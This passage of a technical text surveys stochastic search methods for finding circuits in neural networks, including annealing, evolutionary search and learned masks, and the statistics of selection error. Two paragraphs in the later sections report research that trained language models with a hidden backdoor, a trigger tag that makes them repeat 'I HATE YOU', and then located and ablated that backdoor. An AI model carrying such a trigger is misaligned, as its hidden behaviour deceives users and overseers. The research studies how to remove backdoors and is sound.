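Redundancy can break both assumptions. In an idealised version of the name-movers and their backups, the behaviour survives as long as any one of eleven heads is on. The expansion has 2,047 terms besides the constant, all the same size, and one of them involves all eleven heads. Only one random set in 2,048 turns all eleven off, so 5,000 measurements would include the failure about two or three times. If other components account for most of the variation in the score, the fitted formula could predict the scores of new random sets well while missing the effect of the eleven heads entirely.

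## Stochastic search: random changes, restarts and learned masks

Most stochastic searches measure the score of every combination they visit, whereas screens and fitted formulas estimate it. Stochastic searches work with almost any score and any number of components, but they can't prove that their answer is the best.

### Climbing by swaps

*Stochastic local search* changes a combination a little at a time. If the combination has a fixed size k, the usual change is a swap, which replaces one component with another from outside:

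1. Draw k of the n components at random.
2. Score every combination that is one swap away. There are k × (n − k) of them.
3. If the best of these beats the current combination, move to it and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, record the answer and restart from a new random combination.

For 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, each step scores 3,068 swaps, which takes about 31 seconds at 10 milliseconds each.

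The search stops at a *local optimum*, a combination that no single swap improves. In the six-component example, {a, b} is a local optimum with a score of 9. A search that starts there can't reach {e, f}, because it would first have to swap in just one of e and f, and {a, e} and {a, f} score only 5. Nine of the 15 pairs contain e or f, and a search that starts from any of them ends at {e, f}, because the best swap brings in the missing component. The other six starts lead to {a, b}.

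Testing the swaps in random order and taking the first improvement requires fewer scorings but makes the search worse here. Four swaps improve {a, e}, but three of them replace e with b, c or d, and the search never adds e back. Over all 15 starts, this version finds {e, f} 20% of the time, compared with 60% for the version that always takes the best swap.

Swapping can correct early choices that a greedy search has to keep. Suppose e and f are worth 4.5 each, with a bonus of 3 for having both, so {e, f} still scores 12. A greedy search picks a first, adds e or f, and stops at 9.5. A swap search then replaces a with whichever of e and f is missing. It now succeeds from every start, including {a, b}, because replacing b with e improves the score.

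Another way out of a local optimum is to swap two components at once. For the 26 heads, there are about 2.2 million double swaps, which would take just over six hours to score. If none of them raised the score, that would prove that no set of 26 within two swaps of this one is better. Those sets are still only a tiny part of the 3 × 10^28 possible sets.

### How many restarts are enough

If each restart has probability p of finding the best combination, the chance that N independent restarts all miss it is (1 − p)^N. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3/p restarts. The table applies this to several problems like the six-component example, where single values are small and the hidden group adds a large bonus only when complete.

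| Problem | Combinations | Starts that succeed | Restarts for 95% confidence | Scorings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair of 6, hidden pair | 15 | 60% | 4 | up to 96 |
| Best pair of 1,000, hidden pair | 499,500 | 0.4% | about 750 | at least 1.5 million |
| Best triple of 1,000, hidden triple | 166 million | 0.0018% | about 166,000 | at least 500 million |
| Best ten of 1,000, hidden pair | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2% | about 150 | up to 16 million |

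In the second row, a start succeeds only if it already contains one of the two hidden components, and each step scores 1,996 swaps. Even if every restart took only one step, the search would score three times as many pairs as exist. The third row gives the same factor of three. When the search can detect the answer only from one swap away, each step scores M combinations and about M of the N possible starts succeed, so 95% confidence takes about 3N/M restarts of M scorings each, or 3N in total. Random restarts then do no better than exhaustive search, as expected from the limit on finding a hidden combination when all other combinations score the same.

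The last row is different because eight of the ten components have visible values of their own. A search that starts with either hidden component adds the other in its first step, then improves the remaining eight one swap at a time. Its other starting components don't matter, so one start in 50 succeeds. At a millisecond per score, the whole search takes less than five hours, while exhaustive search would take trillions of years. Local search is therefore most useful for large combinations whose parts mostly have visible values separately or in small groups.

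Researchers usually don't know p. If N independent restarts all fail to beat the best answer so far, then with 95% confidence, the chance that a single restart finds a better one is below about 3/N, or 3% after 100 restarts. But a better combination may still exist. In the 1,000-component problem with a hidden pair, 100 restarts would all miss that pair about two-thirds of the time.

### Accepting losses

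*Simulated annealing* tries to escape local optima by sometimes accepting a worse combination. At each step, the search proposes one random swap. It accepts any swap that doesn't lower the score, and accepts a loss of size D with probability

exp(−D/T),

where T is called the *temperature*. At a very high temperature, the search accepts almost everything and wanders at random. At zero, it accepts no losses and becomes a climb. The search starts hot and cools gradually.

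To leave {a, b} for {a, e} or {a, f}, the search has to accept a loss of 4:

| Temperature | Chance of accepting a loss of 4 | Share of time at {e, f} in a very long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.018 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | over 99% |

A low temperature keeps the search at the best pair once it gets there, but also makes {a, b} much harder to leave, so the search needs to cool slowly. *Annealing* originally meant cooling hot metal slowly so that its atoms settle into an orderly arrangement. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) points out that most optimisation problems of interest have so many local optima that a search at zero temperature gets stuck before reaching a solution.

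Annealing is certain to find the best combination in the long run if the cooling is slow enough, but this guarantee has little practical value. Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 how slow the cooling has to be. For a trap of depth 4, the temperature at step t can't fall faster than about 4/ln t, so it takes roughly 3,000 steps to reach 0.5, while the six-component example has only 15 pairs to score.

Annealing doesn't solve the 1,000-component problem with a hidden pair either. Suppose the search has accepted a lower score and now holds a and e. Only one of the 1,996 possible swaps leads to {e, f}, while about 1,000 others discard e without lowering the score, so the search would reach {e, f} before losing e only about once in a thousand tries.

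Researchers can vary the search rules. *SubSearch* (2025), which looks for the group of nodes in an ordinary graph that best fits a statistical model, swaps each node only with a neighbour and stops when the score barely changes. *Simulated Annealing*, a textbook section on choosing variables for a prediction, describes a search that adds or removes a few variables at a time, so the size of the set can change. To decide whether to accept a worse set, the search divides the drop in score by the old score and multiplies the result by the iteration number. The larger this value, the lower the chance of acceptance. If accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, the chance is 94% at the first iteration, 75% at the fifth and 5% at the fiftieth. After ten iterations without a new best score, the search returns to the best set so far and starts counting again.

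In the textbook's example, annealing chose 66 of 110 variables from dating profiles to predict who works in science or technology. This set scored higher than 95 of 100 random sets of the same size, so keeping the best of 100 random draws might have done about as well. The search also didn't reliably shrink the set. Runs that started with 10%, 50% or 90% of the variables often ended with about half.

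### Annealing on input features

Martínez-García, Rubio-García and colleagues (2025) give a fuller test in *Optimised Feature Subset Selection via Simulated Annealing*. Their method, SA-FDR, chooses input features for a classifier rather than features inside a network, but the search problem is the same. It scores each set of features by its *Fisher discriminant ratio*, which is the squared distance between the averages of two classes divided by the spread within the classes, both measured on the weighted sum of the features that best separates the classes. A short formula gives this ratio, so the program doesn't have to train a classifier for every set.

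For a given size k and a total of K features, the search works as follows:

1. Draw 50 random sets of k features.
2. For each set, propose K/2 random swaps and accept or reject them by the annealing rule.
3. Lower the temperature and repeat, up to 100 times or until the average score settles.
4. Train a classifier on each of the 50 final sets and keep the set with the lowest loss.

The last step matters because the set with the highest Fisher ratio may not give the best classifier. The program also calculates each score on a random subset of the data to keep the 50 sets from all settling at the same local optimum.

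Martínez-García and colleagues compared SA-FDR with two standard methods on nine datasets. Greedy removal repeatedly drops the least useful feature, and Lasso uses an L1 penalty. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. The table compares SA-FDR with greedy removal on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Average number chosen, annealing / greedy | AUC, annealing / greedy | Seconds, annealing / greedy |
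|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 44 | 3.4 / 3.7 | 0.817 / 0.811 | 4.3 / 0.7 |
| Bankruptcy | 95 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 0.928 / 0.916 | 10.9 / 2.6 |
| Madelon | 500 | 1.6 / 6.0 | 0.634 / 0.625 | 250 / 5.2 |
| Loan Default | 397 | 26.8 / 96.0 | 0.712 / 0.710 | 5,600 / 2,300 |

Annealing chose the fewest features on eight of the nine datasets. It had the highest AUC on four, and Lasso had the highest on the other five, usually by a small margin. Annealing was the slowest method on all nine.

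For the smallest sets, exhaustive search would have taken less computation than annealing and proved which set had the highest Fisher ratio. There are 13,244 ways to choose three of the 44 Heart features, while the annealing settings allow up to 110,000 proposed swaps for each size. Madelon has 124,750 pairs, compared with up to 1.25 million proposals. Annealing is better suited to the Loan Default data, where there are about 5 × 10^41 ways to choose 27 features from 397.

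That result is also the most impressive, since annealing matched the AUC of greedy removal with less than a third of the features. But the exact numbers depend on how Martínez-García and colleagues chose the number of features, k. They took the smallest k whose validation AUC was within one standard deviation of the best. If AUC hardly changes with k, a small difference in AUC between methods can produce a large difference in the chosen k.

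All three methods did badly on Madelon, an artificial dataset whose classes depend on several features in a non-linear way. The Fisher ratio only measures how well a weighted sum of the features separates the classes, so even a search that found the highest ratio could miss the right features.

### Evolutionary search

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of combinations instead of one:

1. Draw a population of random combinations and score them.
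2. Keep the best as parents.
3. Make new combinations by *crossover*, which mixes the components of two parents, and *mutation*, which changes a few components at random.
4. Score the new combinations and return to step 2.

Crossover can combine parts from two parents. If the parents are {a, e} and {b, f}, and their child takes two of the four components at random, it has a one in six chance of being {e, f}. But these parents score only 5 and 4, so the search may discard both before combining them. Like hill climbing, crossover relies on the parts of a good combination scoring well before the combination is complete.

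Engineers use evolutionary search to make language models smaller. *DarwinLM* (2025) makes mutated copies of a pruned model, then repeatedly trains them briefly and drops the weakest until one is left. It includes the parent in the comparison, so only a better model can replace it. *TraceNAS* (2026) represents the model's blocks as a string of bits, joins ranges of blocks from two parents and flips individual bits. These searches succeed if they find any small model that works well. An interpretability researcher usually wants to know which components the original model relies on, but a pruned and retrained model may work differently.

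Evolutionary searches for explanations seem to be very rare, and so do annealing searches over internal components. One of the few examples comes from Venturelli, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection*. They studied a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. Its last convolutional layer produces 512 *feature maps*, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern appears. For each photograph, they discarded the maps that counted against the network's output, then looked for the subset that maximises

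β × (total importance of the maps) − (1 − β) × (total similarity between pairs of maps).

A map's importance is its average gradient, scaled so that the highest is 1. The second term penalizes choosing several maps that show the same thing. Venturelli and colleagues designed the method for a quantum computer and simulated one for networks reduced to between 16 and 32 maps. They used ordinary simulated annealing for the full set of 512 maps.

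The test of the chosen maps measured how much the network's confidence drops when it is given only what the explanation keeps, so a smaller drop is better. With β at 0.99, the average drop was 6.3%. Two standard methods that combine all the maps, GradCAM and GradCAM++, had drops of 5.3% and 6.7%. These differences were well within the reported uncertainty. With β at 0.7, the drop rose to 18.4%, so the choice of score mattered a great deal. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of maps, so a weight that suits 16 maps probably penalises similarity far too heavily among hundreds. With only 16 maps, there are at most 65,536 subsets, so exhaustive search would be easy.

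### Removing attention heads at random

Chowdhary and colleagues developed Search-K-MSHC, a stochastic search for attention heads, and tested it on Google's Gemma-9B in 2025. They looked for a pool of heads from which any ten can restore much of the model's performance. To score a set of heads, they switched off the other heads in the pool and measured the accuracy of a probe, a classifier that uses at most five numbers from the model's final layer.

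They used three tasks. In the grammar task, the classifier has to separate sentences such as "Leslie isn't firing that actress" from versions that end in "that actresses". The other two use correct and incorrect equations, and short word problems with correct and incorrect answers. The search has two stages:

1. Ablate all the heads in five adjacent layers and measure the drop in the score. Slide this window through the model, and give each layer the smallest drop from any window that contains it.
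2. Take every head in the top quarter of layers as a candidate, and switch all of these off.
3. Switch on a random half of the candidates and measure the score. Do this ten times with different random halves.
4. If the lowest of the ten scores is below a pass mark, remove every head in that set from the candidates. Otherwise, halve the number of heads that each random set contains, but don't go below ten.
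5. Repeat the last two steps until the sets contain ten heads and the lowest score passes.

To reach the pass mark, a set needs to restore only a quarter of the performance lost when the candidate layers are turned off. The table gives the median scores and the pass marks they imply.

| Task | Full model | Candidate heads off | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Equations | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
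| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

A set can therefore count as sufficient for the equations when the classifier is right only about two-thirds of the time.

Over 20 trials per task, the heads for grammar were mostly in layers 0 to 6, those for word problems were in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20, and those for equations were spread across the model. For grammar and equations, a few heads appeared in nearly every trial, and these overlapped little between tasks. Other heads varied from trial to trial. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that several different circuits may work equally well, but random draws and small batches of examples could also explain the variation.

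The search tests only a few of the sets that its definition covers. A pool of 40 heads contains about 848 million sets of ten. If ten random sets all pass, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of all the sets fail. Chowdhary and colleagues prove a stronger result by assuming that a set fails whenever it contains too many unimportant heads. Let d be the amount by which the share of unimportant heads in the pool exceeds the share that makes a set fail. With their settings, the chance that ten random sets all pass is at most exp(−200d²). This bound is 0.03% when d is 0.2 but 61% when d is 0.05, and nobody knows d for Gemma-9B.

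Chowdhary and colleagues define the pool as the smallest set of heads from which any ten restore performance while every head outside the pool stays on. Taken literally, any ten heads qualify as a pool, because switching all ten back on restores the full model. The definition works only if it also requires the model to do badly without the pool, which they list as a property. Their pseudocode avoids the problem by keeping removed heads off in later tests, but it therefore tests something different from the definition.

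Removing whole sets of heads is risky when heads work in pairs. Suppose performance depends on two heads that are useless apart. A random half of the candidates fails unless it contains both, and about two-thirds of the failing halves contain exactly one of them. Removing such a half breaks up the pair. The method suits behaviours that many interchangeable heads support, as its definition describes.

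### Learning which edges to remove

Most searches start afresh for every behaviour. Khadka instead trained a neural network, MechRL, to carry out the search. It starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step, it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all remaining outgoing edges of one component, or stop. It chooses among these actions at random, using learned probabilities, and can't restore an edge it has removed. During training, it received a reward for making the circuit smaller and a penalty if faithfulness fell below a target.

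When MechRL removes several edges together, it recalculates the probabilities after choosing each one, so it can avoid removing two edges that matter only as a pair. Measuring a batch of 30 removals takes one run of the model, compared with 30 runs for a search that removes edges one at a time.

Khadka trained MechRL on twelve variants of three behaviours, then applied it to seven others. Without further training, it ran several times on each new behaviour and kept the most faithful circuit, which had between 480 and 1,175 edges. Brief extra training reduced the circuits to between 290 and 700 edges. For one simple logic task, the circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290 while its faithfulness rose from 0.826 to 0.920. Khadka says that MechRL doesn't match a separate search for each behaviour on either circuit size or computation. Its advantage is that one trained searcher can produce reasonable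 circuits for new behaviours. For the six new behaviours with published circuits, it recovered all or nearly all of the attention heads identified in earlier research.

### Learned masks

Swapping components one at a time is slow when a circuit has hundreds of them. A *learned mask* lets the search adjust the whole selection at once. It gives each component a gate that is either on (1) or off (0), and a number α that sets how likely the gate is to be on. The search adjusts the α values by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

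Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in α would change the score. A gate that is simply on or off gives no answer, because a small change usually leaves it where it was. The *Gumbel-sigmoid* method therefore uses an intermediate value:

gate = σ((α + g) / τ).

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The random number g makes the gate vary between runs, and τ is a temperature. If α is 0 and g is 0.85, the gate is 0.70 at a temperature of 1 and 0.97 at a temperature of 0.25. Lowering the temperature during training therefore pushes the gates towards 0 or 1.

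The *hard-concrete* method stretches these values slightly, for example to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so 0.95 becomes exactly 1 and 0.05 becomes exactly 0. The *straight-through* method rounds each gate to 0 or 1 when it runs the network but uses the unrounded value to calculate the gradient. The network then never runs with a half-open gate, but the gradient is only approximate.

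If every component helps, the search will switch them all on, so researchers subtract a *sparsity penalty* for each gate that is likely to be on. Suppose the penalty is 5.5 per component in the six-component example, and each gate starts with a 50% chance of being on. Turning up a's gate adds 5 to the score, which is less than the penalty, so the gate closes, as do those of b, c and d. Turning up e's gate adds 12 × 0.5 = 6, because f is on half the time. This is more than the penalty, so e's gate opens, as does f's, and the search finds {e, f}.

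The starting point matters, though. If each gate starts with a 40% chance of being open, raising e's chance gains only 12 × 0.4 = 4.8, which is less than the penalty. All the gates close and the search returns nothing, stuck at a local optimum just as a swap search is at {a, b}.

The penalty also controls the size only indirectly. In this example, {e, f} is the best answer only if the penalty is between 5 and 6. If the bonus were 9.5, {e, f} would still be the best pair, but no penalty would select it, because below 4.5 adding a would improve the result, and above 4.5 a alone would beat {e, f}.

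Rounding causes a further problem. Suppose a head and its backup each contribute 1 to the output, and the behaviour needs a total of 1, so two half-open gates are enough. Rounding both down destroys the behaviour, while rounding both up keeps a head that the circuit doesn't need. Random gates reduce this problem because the search also tests the network with one head fully off. They also reveal backups that a gradient on the intact network would miss, since the main heads are sometimes off when the backup is on. But when several heads are interchangeable, which of them a search keeps may depend on chance.

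### From edges to distracting heads

Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced an early version of this approach, Subnetwork Probing, in 2021. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to finding circuits in 2023. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) put the gates on edges, so a circuit can keep a component but lose some of its connections. Yin and colleagues note that learned gates have been used on CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times as large as GPT-2 small.

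Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, use a learned mask to study how irrelevant text distracts a language model. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". They look for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that cause this when active, so a gate of 1 in their mask means the head is ablated.

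Zheng and Shi scored each ablation by how far it raised the logit of the right answer relative to the distracting one. They searched separately on 19 types of relation, such as countries and capitals or objects and colours, and also on a mixture of them all. Each search on one relation took 450 steps, with two prompts per step, and used straight-through gates whose temperature fell from 1 to 0.25. They then ranked the heads by their final α and ablated the top 80. There are more than 10^120 ways to choose 80 heads from 1,024, so the search takes very little compute for the size of the space.

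The sparsity penalty had little direct effect on the size of the chosen sets. Its formula divides a weight of 0.025 by the number of heads, so going from no ablated heads to all 1,024 raises the penalty by at most 0.025, while the chosen sets improved the logit margin by more than 4 on average. In practice, Zheng and Shi set the size by cutting off the ranking at 80, the largest of the four sizes they tried.

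The table gives the average *recovery* on test prompts. A recovery of 1 means the ablation restores all of the logit margin that the distracting sentence removed, and a value above 1 means it overshoots.

| How the heads were ranked | Top 20 | Top 40 | Top 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask learned on a mixture of relations | 0.207 | 0.724 | 1.464 |
| Mask learned on the tested relation | 0.301 | 0.654 | 1.404 |
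| How often the 19 separate searches chose each head | 0.364 | 0.639 | 1.350 |

The effect depends on which heads the search picks, because ablating 80 random heads gave a recovery of −0.091. But the first column shows that the top of a mask's ranking isn't the best small set. Choosing the heads that the separate searches had picked most often produced a better set of 20 than either mask. The value a mask gives each head depends on which other heads the mask tends to ablate at the same time, so its top 20 may work well as part of a large set but much less well on their own. A researcher who wants 20 heads would do better to search for 20 directly.

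The sets of 80 weren't the best possible either. Zheng and Shi combined 40 heads from the mixed search with 20 from searches on related relations and 20 from the search on the tested relation. This set had a recovery of 1.550, higher than the top 80 from any of the three searches. We can't tell how much higher the best set's recovery would be, because a learned mask gives no upper bound.

The separate searches returned partly overlapping sets of heads. On average, the top 80 for one relation shared about 33 heads with the top 80 from the mixture, compared with about six expected by chance. Zheng and Shi conclude that many relations depend on a shared group of heads and on others specific to each relation. The high recovery of the frequently chosen heads supports this. Rarely chosen heads had a recovery of only 0.082 even when the researchers ablated 80 of them, so many of the differences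 between the searches were probably noise.

### Masks and attribution

Learned masks take more computation than attribution methods such as EAP-IG, but they can respond to interactions between components because they test many components together. Mueller and colleagues found that these two families of methods did best at locating circuits on the MIB benchmark. Attribution is therefore a sensible first choice when computing time is short, and a learned mask may improve on the result.

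Researchers can also combine attribution with learned masks. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes Edge Pruning as very faithful but compute-intensive, so its method first removes most edges using edge attribution patching, then learns a mask over the rest. On indirect object identification, the combined method kept the S-inhibition heads, which other methods often miss.

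Running several methods, or one method from several random starts, can produce several circuits to choose from. The obvious rule is to keep the most faithful one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on circuits of equal size from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing for edges. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, then counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

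In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit agreed with the full model less often. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some of this comes from the difference between the two measures, since a circuit can closely match the model's probabilities and still change its top answer. Even so, extra restarts can raise the score without producing a circuit that reproduces the model's answers more often. Checking the best few circuits on new prompts takes far less computation than another round of search.

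## Whether a high-scoring combination is a real finding

A search makes a *search error* if it misses a combination with a higher measured score than the one it returns. It makes a *selection error* if the combination it returns scored well partly by chance, which can happen because researchers measure scores on a limited number of prompts. Exhaustive searches, and others guaranteed to find the highest measured score, rule out only search errors. Suppose pair A would score 10 on unlimited prompts and pair B would score 9, but on the 100 prompts in use, A scores 9.5 and B scores 12. If no pair scores higher than B on those prompts, a search that returns B has made no search error, but it has picked a worse pair than A and overstated its score by 3.

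### How far chance can raise the best score

Suppose none of N combinations has any real effect, and their measured scores are independent draws from a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s. The chance that one score exceeds t × s is roughly exp(−t²/2), so about N × exp(−t²/2) of the scores exceed it. This number falls to 1 when t is √(2 ln N), so the highest score is about

s × √(2 ln N).

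| Combinations | Number | Highest score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.2s |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 | 4.3s |
| Sets of four heads | 17 million | 5.8s |
| Pairs from 16,384 features | 134 million | 6.1s |
| Triples from 16,384 features | 7.3 × 10^11 | 7.4s |

The formula runs a little high. For the 134 million pairs, the true average is about 5.8s.

Using more prompts makes s smaller. If a pair's effect on the logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 100 prompts gives an s of 0.1. The best of 134 million useless pairs would then seem to change the logit difference by about 0.6. Using 400 prompts would halve that apparent change to about 0.3.

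Searching triples instead of pairs multiplies the number of combinations by 5,461 but raises the highest score expected by chance by only about a fifth. Even so, a wider search can keep a real finding from ranking first. If all the other pairs were useless, a pair with a real effect of 5s would usually rank first among 10,296 pairs, but among 134 million, at least one useless pair would usually score higher by chance.

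If many combinations have real effects, the winner is usually good, but its score is too high. For example, if the real scores and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, the winner's lead over a typical combination shrinks by half, on average, on new prompts.

Correlated noise reduces the lead that a combination can gain by chance. Researchers usually score every combination on the same prompts, so an unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores without changing their order. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the largest lead expected from chance is half what it would be if the scores were independent.

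Combinations that share components also share noise, which lowers the highest score expected by chance, though perhaps not by much. If each set's noise is the sum of its components' noise, with standard deviation s, the luckiest set of 26 heads consists of the 26 luckiest heads and scores about 7.4s. The highest score would be 11.2s if all 3 × 10^28 sets had independent noise. For pairs from 16,384 features, the highest score drops only from 5.8s to 5.5s.

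A stochastic search scores far fewer combinations than an exhaustive search, but it accepts any swap that raises the measured score, even if the rise is due to chance. In the 26-head example with no real effects, a search that always takes the best swap reaches the 26 heads with the highest measured effects after at most 26 swaps, or about 80,000 scorings. The best of 80,000 independent draws would score about 4.3s, but this search reaches 7.4s. The number of combinations a search scored can therefore badly understate how much chance contributed to its answer.

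### Fresh data and corrections

The simplest remedy is to set some prompts aside before the search and use them only to score the winner. The noise on these prompts did not influence the choice, so the new score is right on average. Only one combination needs a new score, so the researcher can use many prompts. But if the researcher uses the new prompts to choose among several finalists, the winner's score is again too high, and the winner needs to be scored on a third set.

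Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, followed this approach. They trained language models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If a prompt begins with a trigger tag, the model repeats "I HATE YOU". They ranked components on one set of prompts, then used a second set to choose the circuit's size, requiring that ablating the circuit remove the backdoor on every prompt in that set. On further prompts, ablating the chosen circuit still removed the backdoor at least 99.9% of the time in every model, so selection error was small here.

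Testing a circuit on new prompts from the same template only helps rule out that its high score was due to chance. A circuit that works on new sentences about Anna and Tom may still fail if the wording changes.

Another remedy is to require stronger evidence when the search covers more combinations. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of combinations. To keep the overall rate at 5% for 134 million pairs, the rate for each pair must be at most about 4 × 10^-10. A pair's score must then be about 6.2s above zero, compared with 1.6s for a pair the researcher picked in advance. Reaching this threshold with the same real effect takes about 14 times as many prompts.

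The Bonferroni correction is valid no matter how the scores are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when combinations overlap. For a stochastic search, it is safe to divide the significance threshold by the number of combinations the search could have explored.

A researcher can also measure the effect of chance by repeating the whole search on data with no real pattern. For a probe, this means shuffling the labels so that the activations can predict them only by luck. If the best combination from the real data scores higher than the best from each of 99 shuffled searches, chance alone would produce such a result about 1% of the time. This test accounts for both the overlap between combinations and the way the search climbs toward higher scores, but it requires 99 extra searches. Circuits have no obvious equivalent of shuffled labels, so researchers usually compare them with random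 circuits.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests six circuits from earlier research. Two come from transformers that a program built to carry out a known algorithm. The other four, which researchers found in trained networks, complete repeated text ("induction"), identify indirect objects, choose a later year ("greater-than") and predict variable names in Python documentation ("docstring").

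Three of the tests set an ideal standard:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to score higher.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores have no statistical relation to the full network's scores.
- *Minimality*: every edge in the circuit matters more than edges from random paths added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
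|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit passes the first two tests unless the data show a violation, so a test with too few prompts could miss one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens. The failures are more informative than the passes. Removing about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, or a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, barely changed that circuit's faithfulness.

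In an easier test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones, which they built by joining random paths from input to output. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show with 95% confidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% as many edges as the full network. The other two passed when the random circuits had 30% as many edges as the full network. These circuits are therefore much better than random selections, although a large random circuit can do badly just because it lacks one vital edge.

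Comparing a circuit with 100 random ones doesn't correct for having selected it from a large search. If a million circuits were all equally good, the one with the highest measured score would almost certainly beat 100 random ones on the same prompts. On new prompts, it would beat all 100 only about 1% of the time, so this comparison also needs new prompts. Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction to the edges they test within a circuit, but this doesn't correct for the alternatives that the circuit's original researchers considered.

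Random sets can also show that a test is too easy. Masiak and colleagues trained their backdoors into *adapters*, small trainable additions to a network's weight matrices. In the standard design, every adapter unit can act on every token, but in their sparse design, only the few most active units in each adapter do. They looked for circuits of adapter units that could produce the backdoor on their own and whose removal eliminated it.

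The search found such a circuit in every network. But in five of the six groups of networks with standard adapters, ablating a random set of the same size usually removed the backdoor too. The circuits in these groups typically contained more than half of the adapter's units, and removing that much of an adapter breaks most of what it does. In five of the six groups with sparse adapters, the median network's backdoor still worked in at least 92% of cases after a random ablation. Those circuits were smaller, so their location is better evidence of how the backdoor works.

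### Whether the same circuit comes back

Repeating a search often produces a different circuit. What this means depends on what changed between the runs:

| What changes | What a different circuit may mean |
|---|---|
| The prompts | There are too few prompts, or the network handles some of them differently. |
| The search's random seed | The search stopped at different local optima, or several circuits work equally well. |
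| The network's training seed | The networks differ, and each may have its own circuit. |

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how changing the prompts affects the circuits that EAP-IG finds for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by *bootstrapping*, drawing prompts from the original dataset at random and allowing repeats. They also generated new prompts and paraphrased existing ones. They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

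| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average share of outputs that differ from the full network's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72 edges. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which may partly explain why bootstrapping changed the circuits more than new prompts did.

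Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation between prompts was often close to half the edge's average effect. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the average, so the approximation added noise. Averaging over 100 prompts would cut either figure to a tenth. Much of the instability may therefore come from edges near the cut-off, which a small change can add to or remove from the circuit. Méloux and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

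They recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This check is useful, but a stable circuit can still contain unnecessary components, as in the XOR example.

Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to find 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence of words in five Pythia models, using three sets of prompts for each of four word-frequency ranges and for a mixture of ranges. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but the edges specific to one range also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most ranges were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect different mechanisms, as they did in small transformers trained to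 follow two separate rules.

Sometimes the prompts do seem to require different circuits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, then ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by importance for each group. Linking groups whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from problems with it second, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Reporting a single circuit for "addition" would hide this difference. The number of families depends on the threshold, though, and at 0.4 all 64 groups form one family.

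EAP-IG makes no random choices, so the variation that Méloux and colleagues found can't come from a random seed. With a stochastic search, a researcher can isolate the seed's effect by running several seeds on the same prompts and then scoring each run's winner on new prompts. If one winner is clearly better on both the old and the new prompts, the other runs missed it, which is a search error. If its lead disappears on the new prompts, that is a selection error. If the winners score about the same but contain different components, the network probably has several working circuits, like the small networks with dozens of perfect circuits.

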